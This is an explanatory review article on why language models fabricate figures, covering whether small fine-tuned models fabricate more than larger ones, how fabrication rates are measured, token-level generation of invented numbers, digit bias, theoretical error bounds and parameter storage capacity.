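# Hallucinated statistics in fine-tuned language models: whether and why small tuned models fabricate more figures than larger base models

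## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models often produce figures, such as percentages, counts and sums of money, that no source supports. Researchers call such figures hallucinated or fabricated. A common claim is that small models that have been fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) fabricate more figures than larger base models do.

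Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, had a small model summarise a short excerpt from Nvidia's annual filing. Apart from the year, the only figure in the excerpt was a 142% rise in data-centre revenue. The original model paraphrased the excerpt faithfully and kept the 142%. After further training on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, the model omitted the 142% and made up figures for revenue (USD 1.3 billion), growth (13%) and operating cash flow (USD 1,038 million).

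None of those figures comes from the excerpt, and none is true. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for that year, up 114%, and operating cash flow of $64.1 billion. The summary's revenue sentence reads well, but its figure is too low by a factor of a hundred. That figure probably had little to do with Nvidia, since "USD 1.3 billion" appeared in 14% of the tuned model's 240 summaries, whatever the input.

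The case fits only the part of the claim about tuning, though. Both versions of the model are the same size, so the further training must account for the difference between them, and the case does not show what a larger model would have done.

### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model predicts text in pieces called *tokens*, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, digits or short runs of digits. It uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, to calculate the probability of every possible next token from the text so far. A model's size is its number of parameters, so "7B" means seven billion.

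In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and gradually adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, points out that statements in this text carry no "true" or "false" labels, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In *supervised fine-tuning*, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should imitate, and training raises the probability of that answer, token by token. Developers usually do one round of this on many kinds of requests, which produces an *instruction-tuned* model that answers a question instead of just continuing the text. A bank or a hospital might then fine-tune that model again on the kinds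 of documents it uses.

Adjusting all seven billion parameters takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the cost by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, the adapter. Take one of the model's tables of parameters, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B (4,096 by r) and A (r by 4,096), so that the model computes with

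W + BA

in place of W (implementations usually multiply BA by a constant). With r = 8, the *rank* that Li and Liu chose, B and A together hold 65,536 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4%. QLoRA goes one step further and stores the frozen parameters in 4 bits each. Seven billion parameters need about 14 GB at 16 bits and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, which explains how Li and Liu could do all their training on one graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Small models are cheap to tune, and this is presumably one reason why "small" and "tuned" so often arrive together.

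The Nvidia summary belongs to the *grounded setting*, in which the model has a text or table from which its figures should come. In the *ungrounded setting*, a user asks for Nvidia's 2025 revenue without supplying a source, and the model has to produce the figure from its parameters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, draws a related distinction between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

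Some figures fall between the settings. If the summary had put data-centre revenue at $115.2 billion, it would have been unfaithful to the excerpt, which doesn't contain that figure. But the figure would not be fabricated, because NVIDIA did report it, and a fabricated figure is one that neither the supplied text nor any real source supports.

Other writers use broader terms. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) note in *Benford's Curse* that "numerical hallucination" has no universally accepted definition, and their own list includes miscounting and wrongly copied numbers as well as invented values. A reported rise in numerical hallucination may therefore consist mostly of arithmetic errors.

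### Three meanings of "base model"

"Base" is probably the most troublesome word in the claim. Kalai and colleagues use it for the *pretrained model*, before any fine-tuning. Li and Liu use it for their *starting model*, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had already been instruction-tuned. People who compare a small tuned model with "a larger base model" often mean a *larger general model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These models have had a lot of training after pretraining and are "base" only in that nobody has specialised them for the task.

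The term "base model" refers to different kinds of model in two papers whose claims might otherwise seem to conflict. Kalai and colleagues argue that even well-trained pretrained models should generate certain kinds of error about facts they failed to learn. Li and Liu tested an instruction-tuned model that was given a text to work from, and report that it almost never invented a sum of money when the text contained none. They credit instruction tuning for this result. That may well be right, but it remains a guess because they did not test the pretrained version of Mistral.

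### Two differences and four models

The claim sets a model that is small and tuned against one that is large and untuned. The two differ in two respects at once. To separate the respects, a researcher needs four models: a small one and a large one, each before and after the same fine-tuning. ("Untuned" means without the fine-tuning under study, so an instruction-tuned starting model counts as untuned.)

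As an invented example, suppose that a small tuned model puts a fabricated figure in 40% of its answers and a large untuned model does so in 10%. At least three different situations would produce that result.

| What causes the gap | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Large, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Tuning alone | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
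| Only the combination | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The column for the small tuned model has the same entry in every row, and so does the column for the large untuned model, so a study that measures only those two models cannot show which row is correct. If size alone causes the fabrication, the remedy is a larger model, and the fine-tuning is harmless. If tuning alone causes it, a larger model tuned the same way will be just as bad, and the money should go into better training examples. If only the combination causes it, either remedy works.

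The same point in symbols: write ST for the fabrication rate of the small tuned model, LU for that of the large untuned one, and SU and LT for the other two. The gap then splits as

ST − LU = (ST − SU) + (SU − LU),

which is the effect of tuning on the small model plus the effect of size among untuned models. It splits equally well as (ST − LT) + (LT − LU), the effect of size among tuned models plus the effect of tuning on the large one. The two splits assign the same share to tuning only if tuning does equal damage at both sizes, and nobody can check that without all four numbers.

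Li and Liu measured a small model before and after tuning, and left the same comparison for a larger model to future work. They think tuning might increase fabrication less in a larger model, or might make its fabrications more plausible and harder to catch.

A comparison of four models can still mislead if the small and large models come from different companies. They will then differ in training text and instruction tuning as well as parameter count, so a difference in how often they fabricate figures can't be attributed to size alone. Two sizes from the same model family make a much cleaner comparison.

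### How many figures, and how many of them unsupported

A model can fabricate more because it states more figures or because fewer of its figures have support. One identity keeps these apart:

fabricated figures per answer = figures stated per answer × share of those figures that are unsupported

An abstention, such as "I don't know", counts as an answer with no figures. If fine-tuning moves a model from one figure per answer to three, and a fifth of the figures are unsupported both before and after, fabricated figures rise from 0.2 to 0.6 per answer even though each figure is no more likely to be fabricated.

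A model can answer more questions correctly and also hallucinate more. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports this for factual claims in general, though not for figures in particular. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had higher accuracy than the older o1 (0.59 against 0.47) but about double the hallucination rate (0.33 against 0.16). OpenAI's explanation is that o3 tends to make more claims overall, both right and wrong.

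OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. It also reports that o3 made 7.7 correct claims per response and GPT-4o made 6.8. If the percentages pool all claims, o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, of which about 1.12 were wrong, and GPT-4o made about 7.8, of which about 1.01 were wrong. The gaps are too small to rank the two models, but the order depends on the denominator, since o3 has fewer errors per claim and GPT-4o has fewer per response.

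The choice of denominator matters much more when models abstain. In the following invented example, two models each get 100 questions that ask for one figure.

| | Model that abstains often | Model that always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Figures stated | 40 | 100 |
| Supported figures | 28 | 75 |
| Fabricated figures | 12 | 25 |
| Fabricated figures per answer | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Share of stated figures that are fabricated | 30% | 25% |

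The model that abstains more often fabricates about half as many figures per answer, but a larger share of the figures it does state are fabricated. A company that sends out thousands of automatic answers should look at the per-answer rate, since it determines the total number of fabricated figures, while a reader who already has a figure needs the per-figure rate to judge the chance that it is fabricated.

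Real models can also rank differently on accuracy than on how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini beat gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24% to 22%. But it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, against 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it abstained on only 1% of them while the other model abstained on 52%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models can correctly describe about people, places and other entities. By its measure, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had equal knowledge, each giving matching descriptions 38.80% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, almost entirely because Llama abstained more often.

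*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) concludes that a fair comparison of abstention holds the answer rate fixed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right hallucinates on only 0.05% of all questions. Another model might do as well if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

Many studies, including Li and Liu's, report the share of answers that contain at least one fabricated figure. Long answers tend to score worse on this measure because they contain more figures that could be wrong. If each figure had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, an answer with one figure would have a 10% chance of containing a fabrication, and an answer with seven would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷). The measure also treats an answer with one fabrication the same as an answer with several. A change in a model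 can therefore look larger or smaller depending on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on the same prompts, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

### Judging a single figure

All of these rates rest on somebody, or some program, deciding whether a given figure is good.

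*Exact match* compares the figure with a reference answer and accepts only the same value in the same form. It is simple, but it rejects some correct answers. For example, NVIDIA's release gives annual revenue as $130.5 billion in one place and $130,497 million in another, and exact match would count these as different answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer that fails exact match may be valid but missing from the reference list, so the failure does not by itself establish a hallucination.

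*Match within a tolerance* counts a value as correct if it is close enough to the reference, often within 1%. Using it instead of exact match can change a result severalfold. On 50 financial calculations, a version of Li and Liu's model trained only on arithmetic got 6% exactly right and 32% right to within 1%.

*Traceability* suits the grounded setting, where a checker can search the supplied text for each figure in the answer. This catches the USD 1.3 billion, but it can also flag correct calculations. If a model reads two years' revenue and correctly writes "up 114%", that figure may not appear in the text. The check can also pass a figure that the text uses to describe something else. NVIDIA's release includes "up 12%" for one quarter's revenue against the previous quarter, so a simple search would pass a summary that gave 12% as the annual growth.

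Automatic checkers also make errors. Li and Liu's program looked for amounts with a currency sign or code, and it flagged 14 of the starting model's 40 summaries of real filings that contained figures. When Li and Liu inspected the output, they found that the model had mostly just copied dollar amounts correctly. They then compared the program with two human annotators on a sample of outputs, excluding cases on which the annotators disagreed. For amounts with a currency marker, the program raised 7 false alarms in 54 clean cases and missed 1 of 88 fabrications. For amounts without one, such as a bare "3.3 billion", it missed 34 of 73 fabrications, so the fabrication rates Li and Liu report for such amounts are best read as minimums.

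## How a model writes a figure it does not know

Suppose a small town, Eastmere, surveyed its households about bicycles, and the result was not in a model's training text. (The town and all its numbers are invented.) A user asks what share of households owned a bicycle in 2023, and the model has so far written "In 2023, the share of Eastmere households that owned a bicycle was".

A number almost always follows words like these. The model has learned that pattern well, so it puts nearly all its probability on digits, even though it has no information about bicycles in Eastmere.

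| Next token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 16% | 20% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Together, the digits get 97% of the probability because the sentence requires a number at this point. That 97% is spread fairly evenly, with no digit above 20%. Everything else shares the remaining 3%, including words that could still lead to an honest answer, such as "not published". The model is therefore already unlikely to abstain; it would have had to do so earlier, in a sentence that began "I don't have".

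The software that runs the model now picks one token, say 3, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities for whatever follows "was 3". It can't delete the 3, though it can write a correction later. Suppose that 4 comes next with a probability of 15%, then a decimal point with 60%, then 2 with 17%, and then a percent sign, which is practically certain. The probability of the whole figure is the product of the steps:

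0.20 × 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.17 ≈ 0.003

So the model answers "34.2%", a figure to which it gave about three chances in a thousand. It includes a decimal place only because published percentages often have one, though from a statistician the same figure would suggest that somebody had measured bicycle ownership to about a tenth of a point. If the user asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, the model might put 99% of its probability on 100 °C, and that answer would look no more certain on the screen than the bicycle figure.

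After writing the invented "34.2%", the model generates each later token from text that includes that figure, so it may continue with "up from 31.8% in 2019, a rise of 2.4 percentage points". The subtraction is correct, but this is no evidence for any of the three figures, because the model generated the second to fit the first and the third to fit both.

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset built from biographies that ChatGPT wrote. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six words. This fits the idea that early errors lead to later ones, but it could also be simply because sentences in a biography tend to open with "he" or the person's name and leave the new information for the end.

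### Why a guess can look stable

The software can pick the next token by sampling or by greedy decoding. *Sampling* draws at random according to the probabilities, so roughly 20 in 100 answers about Eastmere would start with a 3, 18 with a 4 and 16 with a 2. A user who asked several times would soon see the figure change. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) used it in their experiments for *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* because it makes a model's output repeatable. With greedy decoding the model answers "34.2%" every time, which makes the made-up figure look reliable.

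The greedy answer may not be the model's most probable figure. Suppose that after a 5 the model gives 0 a probability of 60%, since "50%" is a common expression, and then gives the percent sign 90%. The probability of "50%" is then 0.12 × 0.60 × 0.90, or about 6.5%, roughly twenty times that of "34.2%". Greedy decoding doesn't produce "50%" because it chose the 3 at the first step.

Rewording a question can reveal the spread of a model's possible answers, since a different prompt gives somewhat different probabilities. In *DefAn*, a large test of short factual answers, Rahman, Usman and colleagues (2024) used 15 wordings to ask Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for Kobe University's place in the QS world ranking for 2022, which was 386. The model answered 334 four times and 386 three times. It gave 62, 195 and 467 once each, gave two different ranges, and stated three times that the university was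 not in the ranking at all. A user who asked only once would have seen no sign that the answer varied.

Improbable tokens were only a weak sign of hallucination when Yeh and colleagues tested them on names, dates and other pieces of text, so a developer who can see the probabilities may not be able to flag fabricated figures by improbability alone. They had a second model, Llama 3 8B, read biographies written by ChatGPT, and scored each piece by how improbable its tokens were. A hallucinated piece scored higher than a correct one only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A more elaborate method, which concentrates on keywords and takes the earlier text into account, reached 78%.

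Those results cover all kinds of content and come from one model reading another's text, so they don't establish how well a model's own probabilities would expose its fabricated figures. But they are consistent with a general difficulty, which is that a token can be improbable either because the model lacks the fact or because there were several good ways to phrase it ("about", "roughly", "nearly"). The probability alone doesn't distinguish the two.

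### Splitting a number into tokens

Eastmere's model wrote one digit at a time. Other models group digits into short runs, so 130497 might take two tokens instead of six. Such a model chooses each run from hundreds of possible ones in a single step.

This can change the figure even if the model's knowledge stays the same. In the Eastmere example, "34" has a probability of 3% (0.20 × 0.15) and "50" has 7.2% (0.12 × 0.60). If the model picked both digits as one token, and no other token had more than 7.2%, greedy decoding would produce "50%" instead of "34.2%". Both figures are fabricated, but "50%" looks like a rough estimate and "34.2%" looks like a survey result. With sampling, each figure would come up as often as before. Real models differ more, because a model trained on longer tokens also learns different probabilities.

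Shao and colleagues mention poor tokenisation as one of the causes that earlier researchers proposed for numerical errors. Tokenisation also limited their own study. They wanted to know which digit a model writes where an answer first goes wrong, but they could not run that analysis on OLMo or Llama 3.1, which put several digits in one token. If the right answer is 847 and the model writes 312 as a single token, there is no separate prediction of the first wrong digit to analyse.

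### Digit frequencies

When a model has no information about a particular quantity, its probabilities still have to come from somewhere. One candidate is simply how often each digit occurs in text. According to *Benford's law*, the first digit of a number in many real collections of data is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao and colleagues counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte text collection for training open models such as OLMo, and found that the frequencies closely followed this law.

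To test whether models learn to favor small digits, researchers assembled seven kinds of arithmetic and algebra task, each with more than 1,000 examples. They balanced the answers so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common and favoring small digits would not help. A model with no preference would write each digit about 10% of the time. Mistral-7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time and wrote 8 and 9 much too rarely. The other models also wrote too many small digits.

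This bias is modest, but it was stronger in the model's wrong answers. Shao and colleagues compared each of Mistral-7B's incorrect answers with the right one and recorded the first digit that differed. The distribution of these digits was close to Benford's law. This suggests that a model's digit preferences affect its answer mainly when its calculation fails.

Shao and colleagues then looked for the preference inside the models. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's position separately. The *logit lens* technique converts the state after any layer into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. When the model was uncertain, the digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers and a larger one in the last few. The late feed-forward parts seemed to be responsible. The researchers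 also measured how strongly each feed-forward neuron favours each digit, and the totals correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text.

To test for a causal effect, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. The digit 1 became less common in all sixteen combinations of four models and four tasks, but accuracy changed little, by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. On linear equations, the intervention corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must have turned about 4.4% of the answers from right to wrong.

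Shao and colleagues regard the corrections as causal evidence that digit bias contributes to errors, and they report that most of the corrected answers had originally gone wrong on small digits. The neurons clearly affect how often the model writes a 1. It is less clear that they account for many mistakes, since almost any disturbance to a model will fix some answers and break others. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful comparison. Shao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the training text causes the bias, which would take an experiment during training.

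These tasks all test arithmetic in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none requires recalling a statistic. Digit habits might well matter more in the Eastmere bicycle example, where no calculation constrains the answer, but that is an extrapolation from these results.

A preference for small digits is also more reasonable outside the benchmark, because many real statistics follow Benford's law. For those, a first digit of 1 is right about 30% of the time, against 11% for a random choice among nine digits. Guessing 1 therefore improves the odds without any information about the particular figure. Auditors look for invented accounts by checking for departures from Benford's law, so they might find nothing odd in figures from a model that reproduces it.

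### Typical values and old values

A model also learns roughly which values are typical for a kind of quantity. Its training data may not include Eastmere's survey, but it includes plenty of figures for bicycle ownership, and these make 34% a more likely continuation than 94%.

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate American economic indicators every hour in the weeks before the official release. The models could not look up the answers, which did not exist yet. When an indicator changed direction sharply, all four models stayed too close to the recent trend. Retail sales rose by 1.7% in March 2026, but the models' final estimates lay between 0.4% and 0.6%. Industrial production fell by 0.5% in the same month, but all four predicted growth.

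These were forecasts of unpublished numbers, so they don't count as fabricated figures, but they do suggest that a model falls back on ordinary values when it must give a number it cannot know. Human forecasters miss turning points too. The professional consensus also predicted growth in industrial production, though it came much closer on retail sales, at 1.4%. Models don't always favour ordinary values, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast economic growth of 4.24% for one quarter, when the consensus was 2.8% and the official figure turned out to be 1.4%.

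In the same study, Qwen3-235B appears to have used an old value. It kept its estimate of the unemployment rate at 3.9% across both months that Zhao and colleagues scored, while the true rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The previous month's rate would normally have been public, and the model could search the web. Zhao and colleagues call the 3.9% a "stale anchor". The model may have remembered it from training or found it on an out-of-date web page, but they did not trace it and kept no record of what the models searched for or retrieved.

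If the 3.9% was once the official rate, then unlike the Eastmere figure, it has a real source and is wrong only as a statement about 2026. A fact-checker who searched for the number alone would find it.

The study also shows that a model's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the week before the March inflation figure came out, Qwen3-80B gave the steadiest estimates of the four models, with the middle half spanning only 0.05 percentage points around 2.65%, but actual inflation was 3.3%. Asking a model the same question many times can therefore show that its answers are widely spread, but not that closely grouped answers are wrong. Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat the same wrong figure, as it presumably did with the "USD 1.3 billion" that kept appearing in Li and Liu's summaries.

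### Are figures worse than other facts?

HalluEntity seems to show that ChatGPT hallucinates numbers more often than other content. Yeh and colleagues divided 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short pieces, which they call entities, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated. The rate was 36.2% among words that a grammatical tagger marked as numbers.

But the 15% is a poor comparison, because entities like "he" and "on", which Yeh and colleagues counted as correct, lower the average. The rate was 33.6% for ordinary nouns, 30.9% for proper nouns and 28.9% for adjectives. Numbers had the highest rate of these groups, but only by 2.6 points. The tagger would also have marked the "9" and "1941" in a birth date as numbers, and a biography probably contains more dates than statistics.

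In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) separate dates from quantities and get a different order. They drew 2,000 facts from a database that links Wikidata, a collection of structured facts, to Wikipedia, and turned them into questions for two models. On the English questions, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 34.2% for dates and other facts about time, 31.7% for relations between things, 16.5% for quantities and 12.8% for geography. Its rate for quantities was below its English average of 22.4%. Both models refused fewer than 3% of the questions, so when they didn't know a fact, they nearly always gave a wrong answer.

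DefAn found a much stronger result in the opposite direction. Rahman and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on about 75,000 prompts, most of them rewordings of a smaller set of questions. One group of prompts asked for the population of Australian regions in a given census year, often for a single age group. Every model had a hallucination rate of 100% on these. The models also rarely gave the same answer across the 15 wordings of a question. The consistency score, which is the share of wordings that gave the most common answer, was 0.07 for every model. The lowest possible score is 1/15, or about 0.07.

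| Study | Rate for figures | Rates for other facts | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 36.2% | Nouns 33.6%, proper nouns 30.9% | Words in ChatGPT biographies, with dates among the numbers |
| Shen and colleagues | 16.5% | Time 34.2%, relations 31.7%, geography 12.8% | GPT-4o's answers to questions in English |
| Rahman and colleagues | Census 100%, university rankings 93% | Nobel winners 35%, conference cities 31% | GPT-3.5's answers to the public questions |

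The studies disagree partly because they count different things as numbers. If Shen and colleagues had grouped dates with quantities, as a grammatical tagger largely does, the combined rate would have been between 16.5% and 34.2%, and much of the conflict with HalluEntity might have disappeared.

The choice of facts matters at least as much. Wikidata tends to hold quantities that somebody thought worth recording, and many of them probably appear in several places. The number of small children in one Australian region in 2001 may appear in only one census table, which the model may never have seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for facts that occur only once in training. Errors on DefAn's census questions are therefore better evidence of how a model handles obscure facts than of how it handles figures in general.

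Finally, a long number is harder to get exactly right because every digit must be correct. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each digit of a six-digit population right, it would get the whole number right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Rahman and colleagues extracted the claim from each answer and matched it against the reference, so a model that put a region's population at "about 1.2 million" would apparently have failed even if that was a good approximation. An answer to a question about which city hosted a conference can't be approximately right in this way.

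Ren and colleagues labelled 800 responses from chats that users had with 25 models in 2023, and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them. The rate was 60% both for maths and number problems and for questions about dates and calendars. These rates are only a rough guide to how often models invent statistics, because they count whole responses by topic, and a response about numbers can fail through bad algebra without including an invented statistic.

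All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date. There is little evidence that well-documented quantities are harder for models than well-documented dates or relationships. The same can't be said of exact values for obscure quantities, which are often what people want when they ask for a statistic.

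## What model size changes: rare figures and limited storage

Apart from lucky guesses, a model without a source text can state an obscure figure correctly only if the figure appeared in its training text and its parameters still hold it. Model size affects only the second condition.

Statistics are often rare in training text and easy to confuse with similar figures. The capital of France appears in a great many documents and in many wordings, whereas the result of Eastmere's bicycle survey might appear in a single council report. That report would probably also give the share of households with a car, the results of earlier surveys and the figures for neighbouring towns, so the right number would be surrounded by many that look almost the same.

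Statistics also come in several versions. Agencies revise their early estimates of economic growth, and both the early and revised figures stay in circulation. Sources can disagree too. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of how well models recall official statistics about Nigeria, takes each indicator from a single source, partly because the World Bank's database and national health surveys give different fertility rates.

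### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a minimum error rate for *arbitrary* facts, which are those a model can't work out from anything else in its training text. The share of Eastmere households with a bicycle is close to arbitrary, whereas the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 follows from the rules of arithmetic.

The proof relies on an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of town statistics, and 200 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. The estimator then gives a 20% chance (200/1,000) that the next such statement would contain a new fact.

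A model is *calibrated* if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. A calibrated model must put at least about 20% of its probability on statements that were not in its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that calibration, though usually desirable in a forecaster, can push a model towards false statements about rare facts.

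In full, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real conditions are mostly worse, so these assumptions probably make the minimum too low. They also assume that all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is less safe for statistics, because typical values give a model some help.

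The number of once-seen facts only indicates how many other facts the text left out. A model might have memorised all 200 once-seen facts, so the bound does not mean that it gets them wrong.

The inequality does not include model size and holds for any training algorithm. If a 7B model and a 70B model train on the same text and are equally well calibrated, they have the same minimum fabrication rate, so a large pretrained model must fabricate too. Larger models usually train on more text, but this may not help much because, as Kalai and Vempala note, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as a collection grows.

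The bound is weak for figures that have few possible values. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,000 possible values, so there are 999 falsehoods for each fact, and the third term is 300/999, or about 0.30. This is more than the 20% in the example, so the bound guarantees nothing. For a six-digit population, the term is only 0.0003. *Innovation* (2026) describes a similar limit, in which the bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

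The later version by Kalai and colleagues mostly removes this weakness, and it allows for prompts and for "I don't know". Each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, and the training text gives either that answer or an abstention. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the share of training examples whose prompt gets an actual answer exactly once in the training text. Again with at least 99% probability,

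error rate ≥ sr − 2/(wrong answers per prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For percentages with one decimal place, the second term is now only 0.2%. With a billion training examples the third is about 0.5%. A singleton rate of 20% therefore implies an error rate of at least 19.3% for a perfectly calibrated model.

Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method can keep its error rate down to about sr. In this idealised setting, a calibrated model with an error rate well above sr is failing on facts that its training text contained. Model size could well affect those errors. A separate bound in the same paper covers models too limited to represent the facts, and Kalai and Vempala also name limited capacity as a possible cause of hallucination.

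Fine-tuned models can still avoid fabrication. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be badly calibrated. But size alone does not make a model abstain when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it.

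### How much a parameter can hold

One *bit* of information is enough to pick between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to pick among 1,024. A percentage with one decimal place has about 1,000 possible values, so it takes about 10 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual information a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, university, employer and other details, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. A model that had narrowed it down to two equally likely dates would hold about 15 of those bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits stored across all the facts and divided by the number of parameters.

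When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether they were deep or shallow. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues obtained a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and increased the amount of data until the models could memorise no more. But a memorised string is not a fact that a model can use to answer a question. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels, so the estimate depends on the set-up.

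Even the low estimates leave plenty of room for statistics. Take 200 countries, 1,000 indicators for each and 20 years of data:

200 × 1,000 × 20 = 4 million figures

At 10 bits each, the 4 million figures come to 40 million bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs 20 million parameters for them, or about 0.3% of a 7B model. The names of the countries and indicators add very little, since all the figures share the same 1,200 names. Some figures have more digits and need more bits, about 20 for a six-digit number, but many need fewer because they are easy to predict from the year before.

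Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained 7B model could store more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They extrapolated from models less than a tenth of that size, but their estimate would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds before 4 million figures filled a 7B model. Limited storage capacity alone therefore can't explain why small models get statistics wrong.

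### Repetition and competing text

The 2 bits per parameter depend on favourable conditions, in which each fact appeared 1,000 times and the training text contained only useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a mixture in which seven-eighths of the training text was junk, consisting of biographies of so many other people that almost none appeared twice. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk could cut capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, from roughly 1 bit per parameter to roughly 0.05.

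The cost of the 4 million figures changes accordingly:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of a 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 repetitions, no junk | 2 | 20 million | 0.3% |
| 1,000 repetitions, then compression to 4 bits | 0.7 | 57 million | 0.8% |
| 100 repetitions, no junk | 1 | 40 million | 0.6% |
| 100 repetitions, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 800 million | 11% |

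Under the last row's assumptions, the figures would take up 80% of a 1B model's capacity but only about 1% of a 70B model's. This is a rough extrapolation from small models and artificial junk data, but it shows how size could matter a lot even though a small model could in principle store all the figures.

The junk seems to slow learning more than it uses up space. It reduced the amount of knowledge stored by a factor of 20 when the useful facts were repeated 100 times, but by a factor of only 3 with 300 repetitions and 1.3 with 1,000, all compared with 100 repetitions and no junk. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Marking every useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the reduction at 100 repetitions from a factor of 20 to 2. Many statistics probably appear far fewer than 100 times, and the text around them is mostly about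 something else.

The kind of repetition matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li found in earlier work that when every copy of a fact used the same wording, a model could recite the text but could almost never answer a question about it. A figure that websites have copied many times from the same table may have this problem. Repetition should help more when the wording varies, as it does when news reports, commentary and textbooks all discuss the unemployment rate.

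The compression row is relevant to small models that people run cheaply. Reducing the finished models to 8 bits per parameter did no noticeable damage, but reducing them to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half. QLoRA's 4-bit storage uses a different method, so the loss may not be the same. Still, comparing a compressed small model with an uncompressed large one would confuse the effects of compression with those of size.

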